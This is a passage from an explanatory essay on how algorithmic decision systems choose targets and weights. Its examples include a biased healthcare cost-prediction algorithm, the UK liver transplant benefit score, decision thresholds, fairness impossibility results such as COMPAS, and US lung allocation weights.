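| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 18.2 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

Each algorithm did best on its own target, so comparing their accuracy can't show which target is right. The choice of target mattered even though the three algorithms also did fairly well on one another's targets and their predictions were highly correlated. The share of Black patients almost doubled between the first row of the table and the last.

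The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This comes from a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no hospital could know in advance. The 46.5 percent therefore measures how large the gap was, and the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a hospital would get by changing the target.

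Doctors helped decide who joined the programme and could have corrected the scores, but their involvement made little difference. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors may not be solely responsible.

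The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, but the result comes from development data and doesn't show how many more Black patients later got places.

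#### Was cost a mistake?

Predicting cost was reasonable for some purposes. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But even a health system that cared only about money might have done better by predicting avoidable costs, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care.

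A health system that wants to help the sickest patients has reason to predict chronic conditions instead. But in a simple count of conditions, high blood pressure counts the same as kidney failure. Obermeyer and colleagues also point out that all these tools assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Some very ill patients may no longer be helped by an extra appointment. Whether to give places to the sickest people or to those whom the programme would help most is a question about goals, and British transplant officials have addressed it openly.

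### The liver transplant benefit score

There are not enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the National Health Service considered for sharing them out. The service could give each liver to the patient most likely to die without it (need), to the patient who would live longest with it (utility), or to the patient who would gain the most extra life from it (benefit). The charity explains that the three goals can't be given equal weight because the liver would go to a different person under each one.

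An invented example shows how. Suppose doctors knew exactly how long three patients would live with and without a transplant.

| Patient's age | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Years gained over a lifetime | Years gained within the next five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| 35 | 2 | 32 | 30 | 3 |
| 32 | 4 | 33 | 29 | 1 |

Need would choose the 64-year-old, utility the 32-year-old and benefit the 35-year-old.

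People chose between these goals deliberately. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, held a conference where participants favoured benefit. A working group then recommended it, patient groups and others examined the plans, and the advisory group on livers approved them. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected the change to bring more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

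The new scheme began in March 2018. Before then, regional transplant centres had mostly chosen patients by need. Now, when a donor dies after a brain injury, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the national list, and the hospital treating the highest scorer gets the first offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them, but it counts only the next five years. In simplified form,

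score = average of min(T₁, 5) − average of min(T₀, 5)

where T₁ is the number of years the patient might live with the transplant, T₀ is the number without it, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets.

The last column of the table shows the three patients' scores under this rule. The 35-year-old would gain 30 years from the liver, but 27 of them fall outside the five-year window. The 64-year-old, who would gain 11 years, now comes first. All three would survive the full five years after a transplant, so a score designed to measure benefit ranks them only by need, meaning how soon they would die without one.

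Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect in the real score in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*. About 85 percent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups have a predicted survival of about 4.5 years out of five. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores. The score doesn't count any years they would gain after the fifth.

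The developers used five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would underestimate the years of life that younger people stood to gain, and that long waits could deprive them of careers and families.

#### What critics found

In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. She used a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team to learn how her age affected her score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

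That may be slightly too strong. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites evidence that the score ranks some older patients who are not yet ill enough to qualify for the list above many, though not necessarily all, younger patients with severe and urgent disease. The scheme was supposed to maximise years of life, so this is still a strange result.

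Critics also found a modelling error, which *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought to wider attention. The score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. As a result, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers built separate models for the two groups from different sources of data, which may have hidden the problem. Unlike the five-year limit, this was a bad prediction of the chosen target, so comparing the predictions with how long cancer patients actually lived could have caught it.

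#### How the transplant authorities and clinicians replied

NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates behind the score in October 2022 to correct the problem with cancer, but kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues note that a 2024 paper about the score listed the limit among its weaknesses without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), who work at transplant hospitals in Leeds and London, defended the scheme in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the essay, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. The reader adds that the old score was also a statistical rule, and that any shortage of livers forces somebody to adopt a rule.

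The evidence on deaths is less clear than this suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts the patients who died within a year of joining the list or left it because their condition had worsened. The figure was 10 to 11 percent before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent in the years since. COVID-19 disrupted some of those years, and the scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing, so it's hard to know how much the score contributed.

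Fewer deaths on the waiting list wouldn't resolve the complaint about age, because that measure counts a death at 30 the same as a death at 65. Deaths could fall while the scheme did worse at its other stated aim, gaining more years of life.

#### The review

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a review and asked patients for their views. In September 2025, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, responded to a late draft. PSC Support's *NLOS* supports the draft's recommendations for a simpler score that focuses on need and considers quality of life. The draft also advised against using age as an unadjusted variable, and called for an appeals process and a score calculator. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review was complete and that the organisation would start implementing it. The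 old score was still in use in the autumn of 2025.

### Three ways a target can fail

The cost algorithm and the five-year limit were both poor measures of what people wanted to achieve. The hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but spending was a poor guide to the needs of Black patients. The transplant service wanted to gain years of life, but its score left out most of the years a young patient would gain.

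Leaving out quality of life is a different failure. The liver score could predict survival perfectly and still give no weight to ending years of misery. One patient in the joint statement could hardly sleep because of constant itching. Another had waited more than three years and could do nothing but nap on the sofa. They object that the goal omits something they value, and a better estimate of how long they will live wouldn't fix that.

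It can be hard to tell whether someone has measured a goal badly or left out a value. For example, most patients get no credit for time spent waiting. The British Liver Trust explains that, according to research, counting it doesn't help to achieve need, utility or benefit. That is a good reply to anyone who thought waiting time would predict who is about to die, but not to someone who thinks three years of waiting earns a patient some priority over a newcomer, because rewarding the wait is a fourth goal.

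Narayanan and colleagues think that automation makes such omissions more likely. Years of life are easy to add up, but it is much harder to decide how much a patient's drinking should count against them, or whether donors should be able to help someone in their own community, and no committee wants to put a number on either. An algorithm lets officials agree on the part they can calculate and avoid arguing about the rest. Narayanan and colleagues also give automation some credit, because a written formula exposes choices that individual doctors used to make without explaining them.

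A target that starts out as a good measure can also get worse once people respond to it, an effect often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a health system gives places in its programme to patients with the most recorded chronic conditions. Doctors who want to help their patients now have a reason to record every borderline diagnosis. Patients whose doctors record more diagnoses would move up the ranking without being any sicker, so even this better proxy for need could become less accurate.

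The liver score once included whether a patient was already in hospital. The danger with such a factor is that, if being in hospital raised a patient's score, a doctor could raise it by admitting them. NHS Blood and Transplant set the factor's effect to zero in May 2023, though not necessarily for this reason.

These examples are hypothetical, but Kusner and Loftus treat such behaviour as a serious warning. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, they argue that if earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people strategically changed their behaviour, another algorithm would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

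### Would better data solve the problem?

Better data can help a lot when someone has measured a goal badly. The hospital's health records already contained the diagnoses and test results that revealed the problem with predicting costs, and the manufacturer removed most of the bias by changing the target. The patient organisations say that transplant researchers now have survival data for longer than five years, so a new score could count more of the years that young patients gain.

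Some limits would remain. Researchers have to wait to learn how long people live after a transplant, and a 20-year survival rate describes patients who were operated on at least 20 years ago, when treatment was different. No record shows how long the same patient would have lived both with and without a new liver. Still, these are problems of prediction, and more or better evidence can reduce them.

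New data can also show that people have started to manipulate a measure, if someone regularly compares the measure with an outcome that is harder to influence. But people still have an incentive to manipulate the measure after each correction, and may change their behaviour again, like the adversaries who do so whenever an algorithm adapts.

Data can't determine which goal to pursue. In the invented table of three patients, doctors know exactly how long everyone will live, but they would still choose a different patient depending on whether the goal was need, utility or benefit. In a real case, the British review had longer survival records available and could have kept benefit as the goal while extending the five-year window, but its draft recommended a score that focuses on need.

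Quality of life raises problems of both measurement and weights. The draft review found that doctors lack well-tested tools for measuring it in people waiting for a liver. Research could supply those tools, but even with a perfect measure, somebody would have to decide how many months of constant itching matter as much as a year of life. Some health bodies already adjust years of life for their quality, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that this can give disabled people lower priority.

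The same limit applies to their three suggested remedies for the age bias: collecting more and better data, adjusting the algorithm so that the ages of liver recipients match society's ideals, and ignoring age, which they like least. The second requires somebody to say what those ideals are. Even if a score counted every year of life correctly, people could still dispute it, because it would put most 60-year-olds behind most 30-year-olds. Some would call that fair because the young have had less of their lives, while others would say a 60-year-old has just as much right to go on living.

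Facts can still change what people want from an algorithm. Someone who supported the benefit score in principle might have changed their mind after seeing in Harrison's calculator how the score affected a 31-year-old. Officials could publish such results before adopting a target, so that patients could object while the target is still easy to change.

But asking people takes time. Narayanan and colleagues cite *Voices in the Code*, a book about an American algorithm for allocating kidneys. Public participation uncovered flaws that the developers had missed, but the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

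## Setting weights between errors and between aims

After people choose a target, they still have to decide how high a predicted risk must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose the hospital's algorithm gives a patient a 20 percent chance of readmission. If the hospital sends a nurse and the patient would have stayed well anyway, that is a false alarm (or false positive). If it doesn't send a nurse and she returns as an emergency, that is a miss (or false negative). A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is.

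### The decision threshold

Let p be the predicted probability of readmission, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. A visit is a mistake only if the patient would have stayed well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Not visiting is a mistake only if she comes back, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. The hospital should visit if

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which is the same as

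p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) starts from the same rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the patient with a 20 percent risk gets no visit. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, and she gets a visit even though her predicted risk is the same.

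Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a money value on either. The formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold. Anyone who acts at a threshold t is treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The British threshold of 10 percent for statins implies a ratio of nine to one. The man who wanted a biopsy if his cancer risk was at least 5 percent was treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The net benefit measure used for the heart-disease models relies on the same ratio. At a threshold of 10 percent, each person treated needlessly subtracts one ninth of what a correctly treated patient adds.

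Working backwards from a cutoff can reveal a weight ratio that nobody chose. If the hospital can afford 100 visits a week, it may visit the 100 patients with the highest scores. If the hundredth patient has a 28 percent risk, the hospital is acting as if a miss were about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

The weights on errors also combine facts with values. Suppose a readmission is 30 times as bad as the cost of a visit, and a visit prevents one readmission in three. Visiting a patient who would otherwise be readmitted then prevents, on average, harm equal to the cost of 10 visits. Subtracting the cost of her own visit leaves 9, so missing her is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the threshold for visiting is a 10 percent risk of readmission. If visits prevented only one readmission in ten, a miss would be twice as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the threshold would be 33 percent.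 Researchers can measure how often visits work, but how bad a readmission is compared with a visit is a value judgment.

### Costs in training or afterwards

The hospital could apply the nine-to-one ratio after training, by using a 10 percent threshold. Or it could put the ratio into the loss function by multiplying the penalty by nine for every patient who came back. Training would then no longer push the output towards the true frequency, q, but towards

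9q / (9q + 1 − q)

This is 69 percent for a group in which 20 percent came back, and exactly 50 percent for a group in which 10 percent came back. A cut-off of 50 percent on the new output therefore selects the same patients as a cut-off of 10 percent on the old one, as long as the model has learned equally well both ways.

Many engineers build the error weights into training, expecting this to reduce the errors that matter most. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design* with neural networks that detect disease in chest X-rays, treating pneumonia as 99 times as important as any other class. They trained one group of networks with that weight in the loss function. They trained the other group without it and converted the outputs afterwards with a formula like the one above. The first group had a higher average weighted loss, 0.805 compared with 0.749, even though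 only that group had been trained to minimise it.

The same thing happened with three other lung and heart conditions and with two sets of ordinary photographs. Autor and colleagues attribute it to the weighted loss. With a weight of 99, the best output is 96 percent for a patient whose true risk is 20 percent and 99 percent for one whose true risk is 50 percent. Telling these two patients apart hardly changes the penalty, so training does little to teach the network the difference.

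The effect on decisions was smaller. Autor and colleagues scored the final classifications, again giving more weight to the emphasised disease. For pneumonia, the average score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 when the weights were applied after training, but for two of the other three conditions the score didn't change. The tests covered only images and used very lopsided weights. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might be better where the early stages of learning are very easy, because it gives a stronger incentive to distinguish between extreme probabilities.

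Gans proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a model trained without anyone's preferences is at least as useful for every possible decision as one trained with them. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have a 5 percent risk and half have a 25 percent risk. A miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a visit is 20 percent. With a model that separates the two groups, the hospital visits the second. Now suppose weighted training produces a cruder model, which mixes the groups so that the real risks are 12 percent in one and 18 percent in the other. Both are below the threshold, so nobody gets a visit. For 200 patients, the error total, with each miss counted as four false alarms, rises from 95 to 120. Changing the threshold can't recover the distinction the model failed to learn.

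One condition is that weighting makes fine distinctions less rewarding. Gans warns that whether it does depends on the overall scale of the weights. The condition fails if builders take the most obvious approach, which is to multiply one penalty by nine and leave the other at 1. Weighted training could then even make the model more informative. The theorem is therefore a reason to test both methods, and the X-ray results suggest what to expect, but neither proves that this hospital would do better by keeping the costs out of training.

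Applying the weights after the model predicts the risk is also practical, because the hospital can change a threshold in a minute without retraining the model. Two patients with the same predicted risk can have different thresholds if one dreads being in hospital and the other dreads having strangers in her home. Keeping the weights separate also makes it easier to see whether people disagree about the risk or about the weights.

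Gans makes an exception for users who can't apply the rule well. He cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. In his model, more informative predictions take more attention to use. A cruder tool with the error weights built in is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. It can also be better if busy staff would ignore the detailed tool.

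However, this exception assumes that staff must use the model's output in its original form. Gans points out that a designer could train the model to predict probabilities and then display a few risk bands or a plain recommendation. A nurse who sees only "visit" or "don't visit" doesn't need to do any arithmetic. But whoever designed the display has chosen the ratio for all her patients, and she may have no way of knowing what it is.

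### Adding up several aims

Choosing a threshold means weighing two kinds of error about one outcome. Officials who allocate organs or school places usually have several aims, and often combine them in a composite score, the sum of each measure multiplied by its weight. Suppose two people need the same organ. On scales from 0 to 1, candidate A scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit, and candidate B scores 0.5 for urgency and 0.7 for benefit.

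| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Weights of 0.4 for urgency and 0.6 for benefit | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights, with the benefit scale doubled | 0.85 | 0.95 |

A comes first if urgency has more than about 43 percent of the weight, and otherwise B does. The ranking also depends on the scale used for benefit, which is easier to overlook (last row of the table). If a benefit score of 1 stands for ten extra years of life, A would gain four years and B seven. If officials decide that a score of 1 should stand for five years instead, everyone's benefit score doubles and B overtakes A, although the weights and both patients' prospects have not changed.

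A weight therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the range of its scale. To deal with this, decision analysts use swing weights, which compare the importance of going from the worst to the best outcome on each scale. Aragón (2026), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, explains them with an imaginary patient called Larry, who will go blind unless he has an operation. The operation has a 70 percent chance of restoring his sight and a 30 percent chance of killing him. For his own well-being, Larry gives 100 to being sighted, 80 to blind and 0 to dead. For his family's well-being, he gives 100 to being sighted, 60 to dead (because he has good life insurance) and 0 to blind.

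To set the weights, Larry has to compare the swing from dead to sighted in his own life with the swing from blind to sighted in his family's. With equal weights, the operation has an expected value of 79 and blindness a value of 40. The operation has the higher expected value until Larry gives about 90 percent of the weight to his own well-being. If death were not a possible outcome, his own scale would run only from blind to sighted. That swing is a fifth as large, so its weight relative to his family's should be a fifth as large too. Asking Larry whether he or his family is "more important" would not take the size of these swings into account.

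#### What data can and can't settle

Data can narrow the choice before anyone sets a weight. Suppose a transplant service simulates four scoring rules and gets these results:

| Rule | Deaths avoided on the waiting list | Extra years lived after transplants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 900 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,150 |

Rule 3 can be ruled out because rule 2 is better on both counts. In the simulation, moving from rule 1 to rule 2 gains recipients 20 years of life for each additional death on the list, while moving from rule 2 to rule 4 gains only 2.5. That may be enough to persuade almost everyone to reject rule 4. But if people disagree about whether 20 years of life among the recipients justify another death on the list, a larger simulation won't resolve the disagreement. An algorithm could estimate what rate past committees accepted, but it couldn't determine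 whether they were right to accept it.

Weighted sums can also rule out a compromise that people would like. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two aims. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced option gets 0.45 and at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. If people want the balanced option, they have to change the scales, which is also a value judgment. Taking the square root of each score makes gains at the bottom of a scale count for more than gains at the top. With equal weights, the balanced option then gets 0.67 and the others still get 0.5.

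### When measures of fairness conflict

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They objected that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same predictions, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people shows.

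| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Miss rate (share of reoffenders not flagged) | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| False-positive rate (share of other people flagged) | 30 percent | 10 percent |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. But someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a flag as someone like that in group 2. No adjustment can remove this gap while the precision and miss rates stay equal, because those two rates and the base rate (b) determine the false-positive rate:

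false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from the share of correct flags in the whole group, which is b × (1 − miss rate). For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, or 3/7 at a precision of 70 percent. Dividing the share of wrong flags by the share of people who will not reoffend, 1 − b, gives the false-positive rate. In group 1, b/(1 − b) is 1, so the rate is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30 percent. In group 2, b/(1 − b) is 1/3, so the rate is 10 percent.

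The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. These findings, often called impossibility results, apply unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The results rule out exact equality, which is a demanding standard. If the base rates were 30 and 25 percent, with the same precision and miss rates, the false-positive rates would be about 13 and 10 percent, a difference many people could accept. Better predictions also narrow the gap. At the original base rates, a tool with a precision of 90 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent would have false-positive rates of 10 and 3 percent. But as the Fragile Families Challenge showed, predictions about people's lives are rarely that good.

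A more fundamental reply is that some of these measures don't capture fairness at all. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued this in 2021 by imagining people who carry coins with known biases. Suppose two rooms hold 100 people each, and every coin has either an 80 percent or a 20 percent chance of landing heads. In room 1, 75 people have 80 percent coins, and in room 2, 25 do. A predictor uses each coin's exact chance, predicting heads for the 80 percent coins and tails for the rest. On average, it will wrongly predict heads for 43 percent of the coins that land tails in room 1, and for 8 percent in room 2. Yet it treats all coins with the same chance in the same way, so it's hard to see how it is unfair to anyone.

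This is a good argument against treating unequal false-positive rates as proof of unfairness. It's less reassuring about real courts, where nobody knows each defendant's true chance of reoffending. The records usually count arrests or convictions, so if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its higher base rate may partly reflect the use of those records to measure reoffending. Wrong flags can also do more damage to a group that has less money for lawyers or bail, even if every score is accurate.

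People can also change what happens after a flag. A gap between false alarm rates of 30 and 10 percent is serious if the flag keeps someone in jail, but matters much less if the flag leads to a text message with their court date. People can make false alarms less harmful in this way without deciding which measure of fairness is correct.

Where the conflict remains, someone has to weigh the fairness measures against each other and against accuracy. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, cites a catalogue of 18 fairness metrics for 39 notions of fairness, and notes that infinitely many measures of accuracy are acceptable. He argues that anyone who cares about several of these measures should combine them in a weighted sum. They can first apply a curve to each measure so that improvements beyond a certain point count for little.

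Kinney's argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that society's preferences must amount to a weighted sum of individuals' preferences if three conditions hold: each person's preferences under uncertainty are consistent, society's are too, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Kinney replaces the individuals with measures of fairness and accuracy.

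Someone could reject the part about indifference. Suppose one policy has an even chance of producing an algorithm that is both fair and accurate or one that is neither. A second policy has an even chance of producing an algorithm that is only fair or one that is only accurate. The expected score on each measure is the same under both policies, so a weighted sum ranks them equally. A cautious official might still prefer the second, because it can't produce an algorithm that is neither fair nor accurate. Even if Kinney is right about the form of the answer, that doesn't settle the weights, which he says are a matter for moral argument.

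### How the United States weights donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, and its lung rules are a rare case in which anyone can look up the weights. OPTN (2020) explains that the old rules sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries. For example, a patient just inside a circle around the donor's hospital came before a patient just outside it. OPTN (2021) proposed replacing the classes with a single Composite Allocation Score to reduce deaths on the waiting list, flights and geographic disparities, and to give children more access. The score came into use in March 2023.

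OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights before and after a controversial revision. Each weight is the maximum number of points, out of 100, that a candidate can get for one attribute.

| Attribute | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
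| Being hard to match by blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor's hospital) | 10 | 15 |

Urgency and survival have equal weights, but their scales have different shapes. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, with each expected year of life, up to five, originally worth 5 points. Points for urgency follow a steep curve. A patient expected to live the whole next year without a transplant got no points, one expected to live half of it got about 4, and one expected to die almost immediately got 25.

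The points worked like exchange rates. Being under 18 was worth as much as four extra years of expected survival. Blood type O was worth 5 points more than type AB, which equaled one extra year of expected survival. Patients with type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with type AB can accept them from anyone, so the extra points made up for a smaller supply.

#### Where the weights came from

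OPTN used several methods to arrive at these numbers. In 2020, it used the analytic hierarchy process, asking patients, professionals and others to compare the attributes in pairs. For example, someone might say that urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as efficiency, and that survival is twice as important as efficiency. The method turns these answers into weights of 57, 29 and 14 percent. If the answers are inconsistent, it finds the weights that fit them as closely as possible. According to OPTN (2020), the lung committee discussed exchange rates in October before its members repeated the exercise.

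Pairwise comparisons are a simple way to consult many people, but a question like "Is urgency more important than efficiency?" is hard to answer without knowing whether efficiency means a shorter drive or a flight across the country. Swing weights are meant to fix this weakness. No one can tell from the answers, either, how many patients would die under the resulting rule.

UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, says its analysts also studied thousands of past candidate lists to estimate how strongly each attribute had affected candidates' order under the old policy. These estimates gave the committee a baseline, but they were not evidence that the old weights were good, and OPTN was replacing the policy partly because it thought they weren't.

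Valapour and other researchers then used simulations to compare six versions of the score with the existing system, running each ten times on data from patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that deaths on the list fell by 36 to 47 percent in the simulations, depending on the version. These results were a strong argument for replacing the old rules, but choosing among the six versions still meant deciding how much other aims, such as access for children, should count.

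*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, found that early on, transplants had increased and deaths on the waiting list had fallen. But Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, recounts that transplant rates for patients with blood type O unexpectedly dropped soon after the launch. The old rules had given priority to patients with exactly the donor's blood type, and the simulations had underestimated the effect of ending that priority. OPTN raised the points for type O in September 2023. New data revealed this failure of prediction and helped to correct it.

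#### The 2025 revision

The next change was mostly to the weights. Federal officials had found that organisations were increasingly giving lungs to patients out of order, skipping people with higher scores. About 15 percent of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. Officials thought this was partly because the new lists mixed patients from many distant hospitals, so offering a lung to each in turn was slow and complicated. Giving more weight to distance would mean the patients at the top of the list came from fewer hospitals.

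OPTN (2025) describes simulations that the lung committee saw on 17 November. In these simulations, raising the weight on efficiency to 15 percent and making the penalty for long distances steeper cut the typical distance by about 100 nautical miles. The median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Transplants also appeared to fall slightly for children and for very short patients, who already had trouble getting lungs.

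All twelve members who voted preferred to leave the score alone and keep watching, partly because out-of-sequence placements had recently begun to fall. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked the 15 percent version and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that version as an emergency measure. According to OPTN (2025), board members discussed the urgency of the problem and whether the recent improvement would last once people no longer felt watched.

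The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which is campaigning against it, reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation has criticised the evidence and the use of an emergency procedure. A study reported by Respiratory Therapy found that emphasising distance disadvantages patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

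OPTN raised the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 percent, but it also replaced the scale, which made the change much larger. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than an otherwise identical patient 400 miles away. Under the new one, the difference is 9 points, equal to the points for almost two extra years of expected survival after the transplant. In one option the committee rejected, the weight stayed at 10 percent and only the scale changed, but simulated deaths on the waiting list still began to rise.

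Taking the 5 extra points from every other attribute in proportion is also a choice, although it may look neutral. Sinha wants the board to reverse the whole change, but suggests that if the higher weight stays, all 5 points should come from the priority for children. That would protect patients with blood type O at the expense of children, while the board's version takes a little from both groups.

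The board had a reason to act that its critics tend to overlook. If one lung in seven bypasses the list, the published weights don't decide who gets that lung. A simpler score that hospitals follow could be fairer in practice than a better one that they ignore. Whether the new weights would improve compliance was a factual question, and the committee had little evidence on it. One participant warned that the weights might make compliance worse, because hospitals would look for other ways to help the patients who had lost points. The committee and the board also disagreed about how much risk to patients an uncertain improvement in compliance could justify, and they could not settle that with the simulation they shared.

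### When fixed weights stop fitting

Even weights that everyone accepts may be right only for the conditions in which people chose them. The hospital's nine-to-one ratio assumes that a wasted visit uses up only a nurse's time. In a bad flu season, each wasted visit may also mean that a sicker patient gets none. If that makes a false alarm three times as harmful, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the patient with a 20 percent risk should no longer get a visit. Nobody's values have changed, but a system with the old ratio built in would still send her a nurse.

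Zhou, Chen and He (2026) criticize fixed weights more broadly in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They write about AI systems that give advice and carry out tasks, but the argument applies to any composite score. They say a single number works only if the aims are measurable, comparable and stable across situations, and if trading one for another is legitimate. In a weighted sum, a helpful enough answer can make up for a breach of someone's privacy. They think some requirements should instead be constraints, which a system must meet however well it does on its other aims. In their view, a system should first work out which aims and constraints apply in its situation, and sometimes it should ask for clarification or pass the decision to a person.

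Organ allocation already works partly like this. Patients normally can't get lungs from a donor with an incompatible blood type, however many points they have, and a doctor who thinks the score misrepresents a patient can ask a review board for an exception.

But constraints don't remove the need for weights. A nurse's visit always carries a small chance that a neighbour will learn the patient is ill, so an absolute ban on risking privacy breaches would forbid every visit. The hospital has to decide what chance of a breach is acceptable, and in doing so it decides how much privacy to risk for the patient's health. Someone also has to decide when a constraint applies. Zhou and colleagues offer a framework for such decisions, but no evidence that systems built on it make better ones. The framework would let a hospital change its threshold during a flu season, but the hospital would still have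 to say what counts as a flu season and how much the threshold should rise.

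## Whether an algorithm can learn the goals and weights itself

Committees, surveys and votes are slow ways to set goals and weights, and the results often satisfy nobody. An algorithm might do better if it learned the goals and weights from data, as it learns to predict readmissions. The usual argument against this has four steps:

1. The right action depends on what people value as well as on the facts.
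2. Facts alone can't show what people ought to value.
3. Someone therefore has to decide how much each value counts.
4. The people who decide should answer to those affected.

The opening step is nearly always true. The exceptions are cases where one option is better on every count.

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot work out how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption. But one assumption may settle many questions. If a hospital accepts that it should do what its patients want, then what they want is a fact that an algorithm can try to learn. The dispute is over how much such an assumption leaves undecided.

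Any system that acts on predictions has weights, even if nobody chose them, so the claim that someone has to decide is too strong. In practice, people can either set the weights deliberately or let them emerge from budgets, habits and training data. An algorithm could learn everyone's values perfectly and still leave open who should decide, because that is a question of authority.

### Learning weights from past decisions

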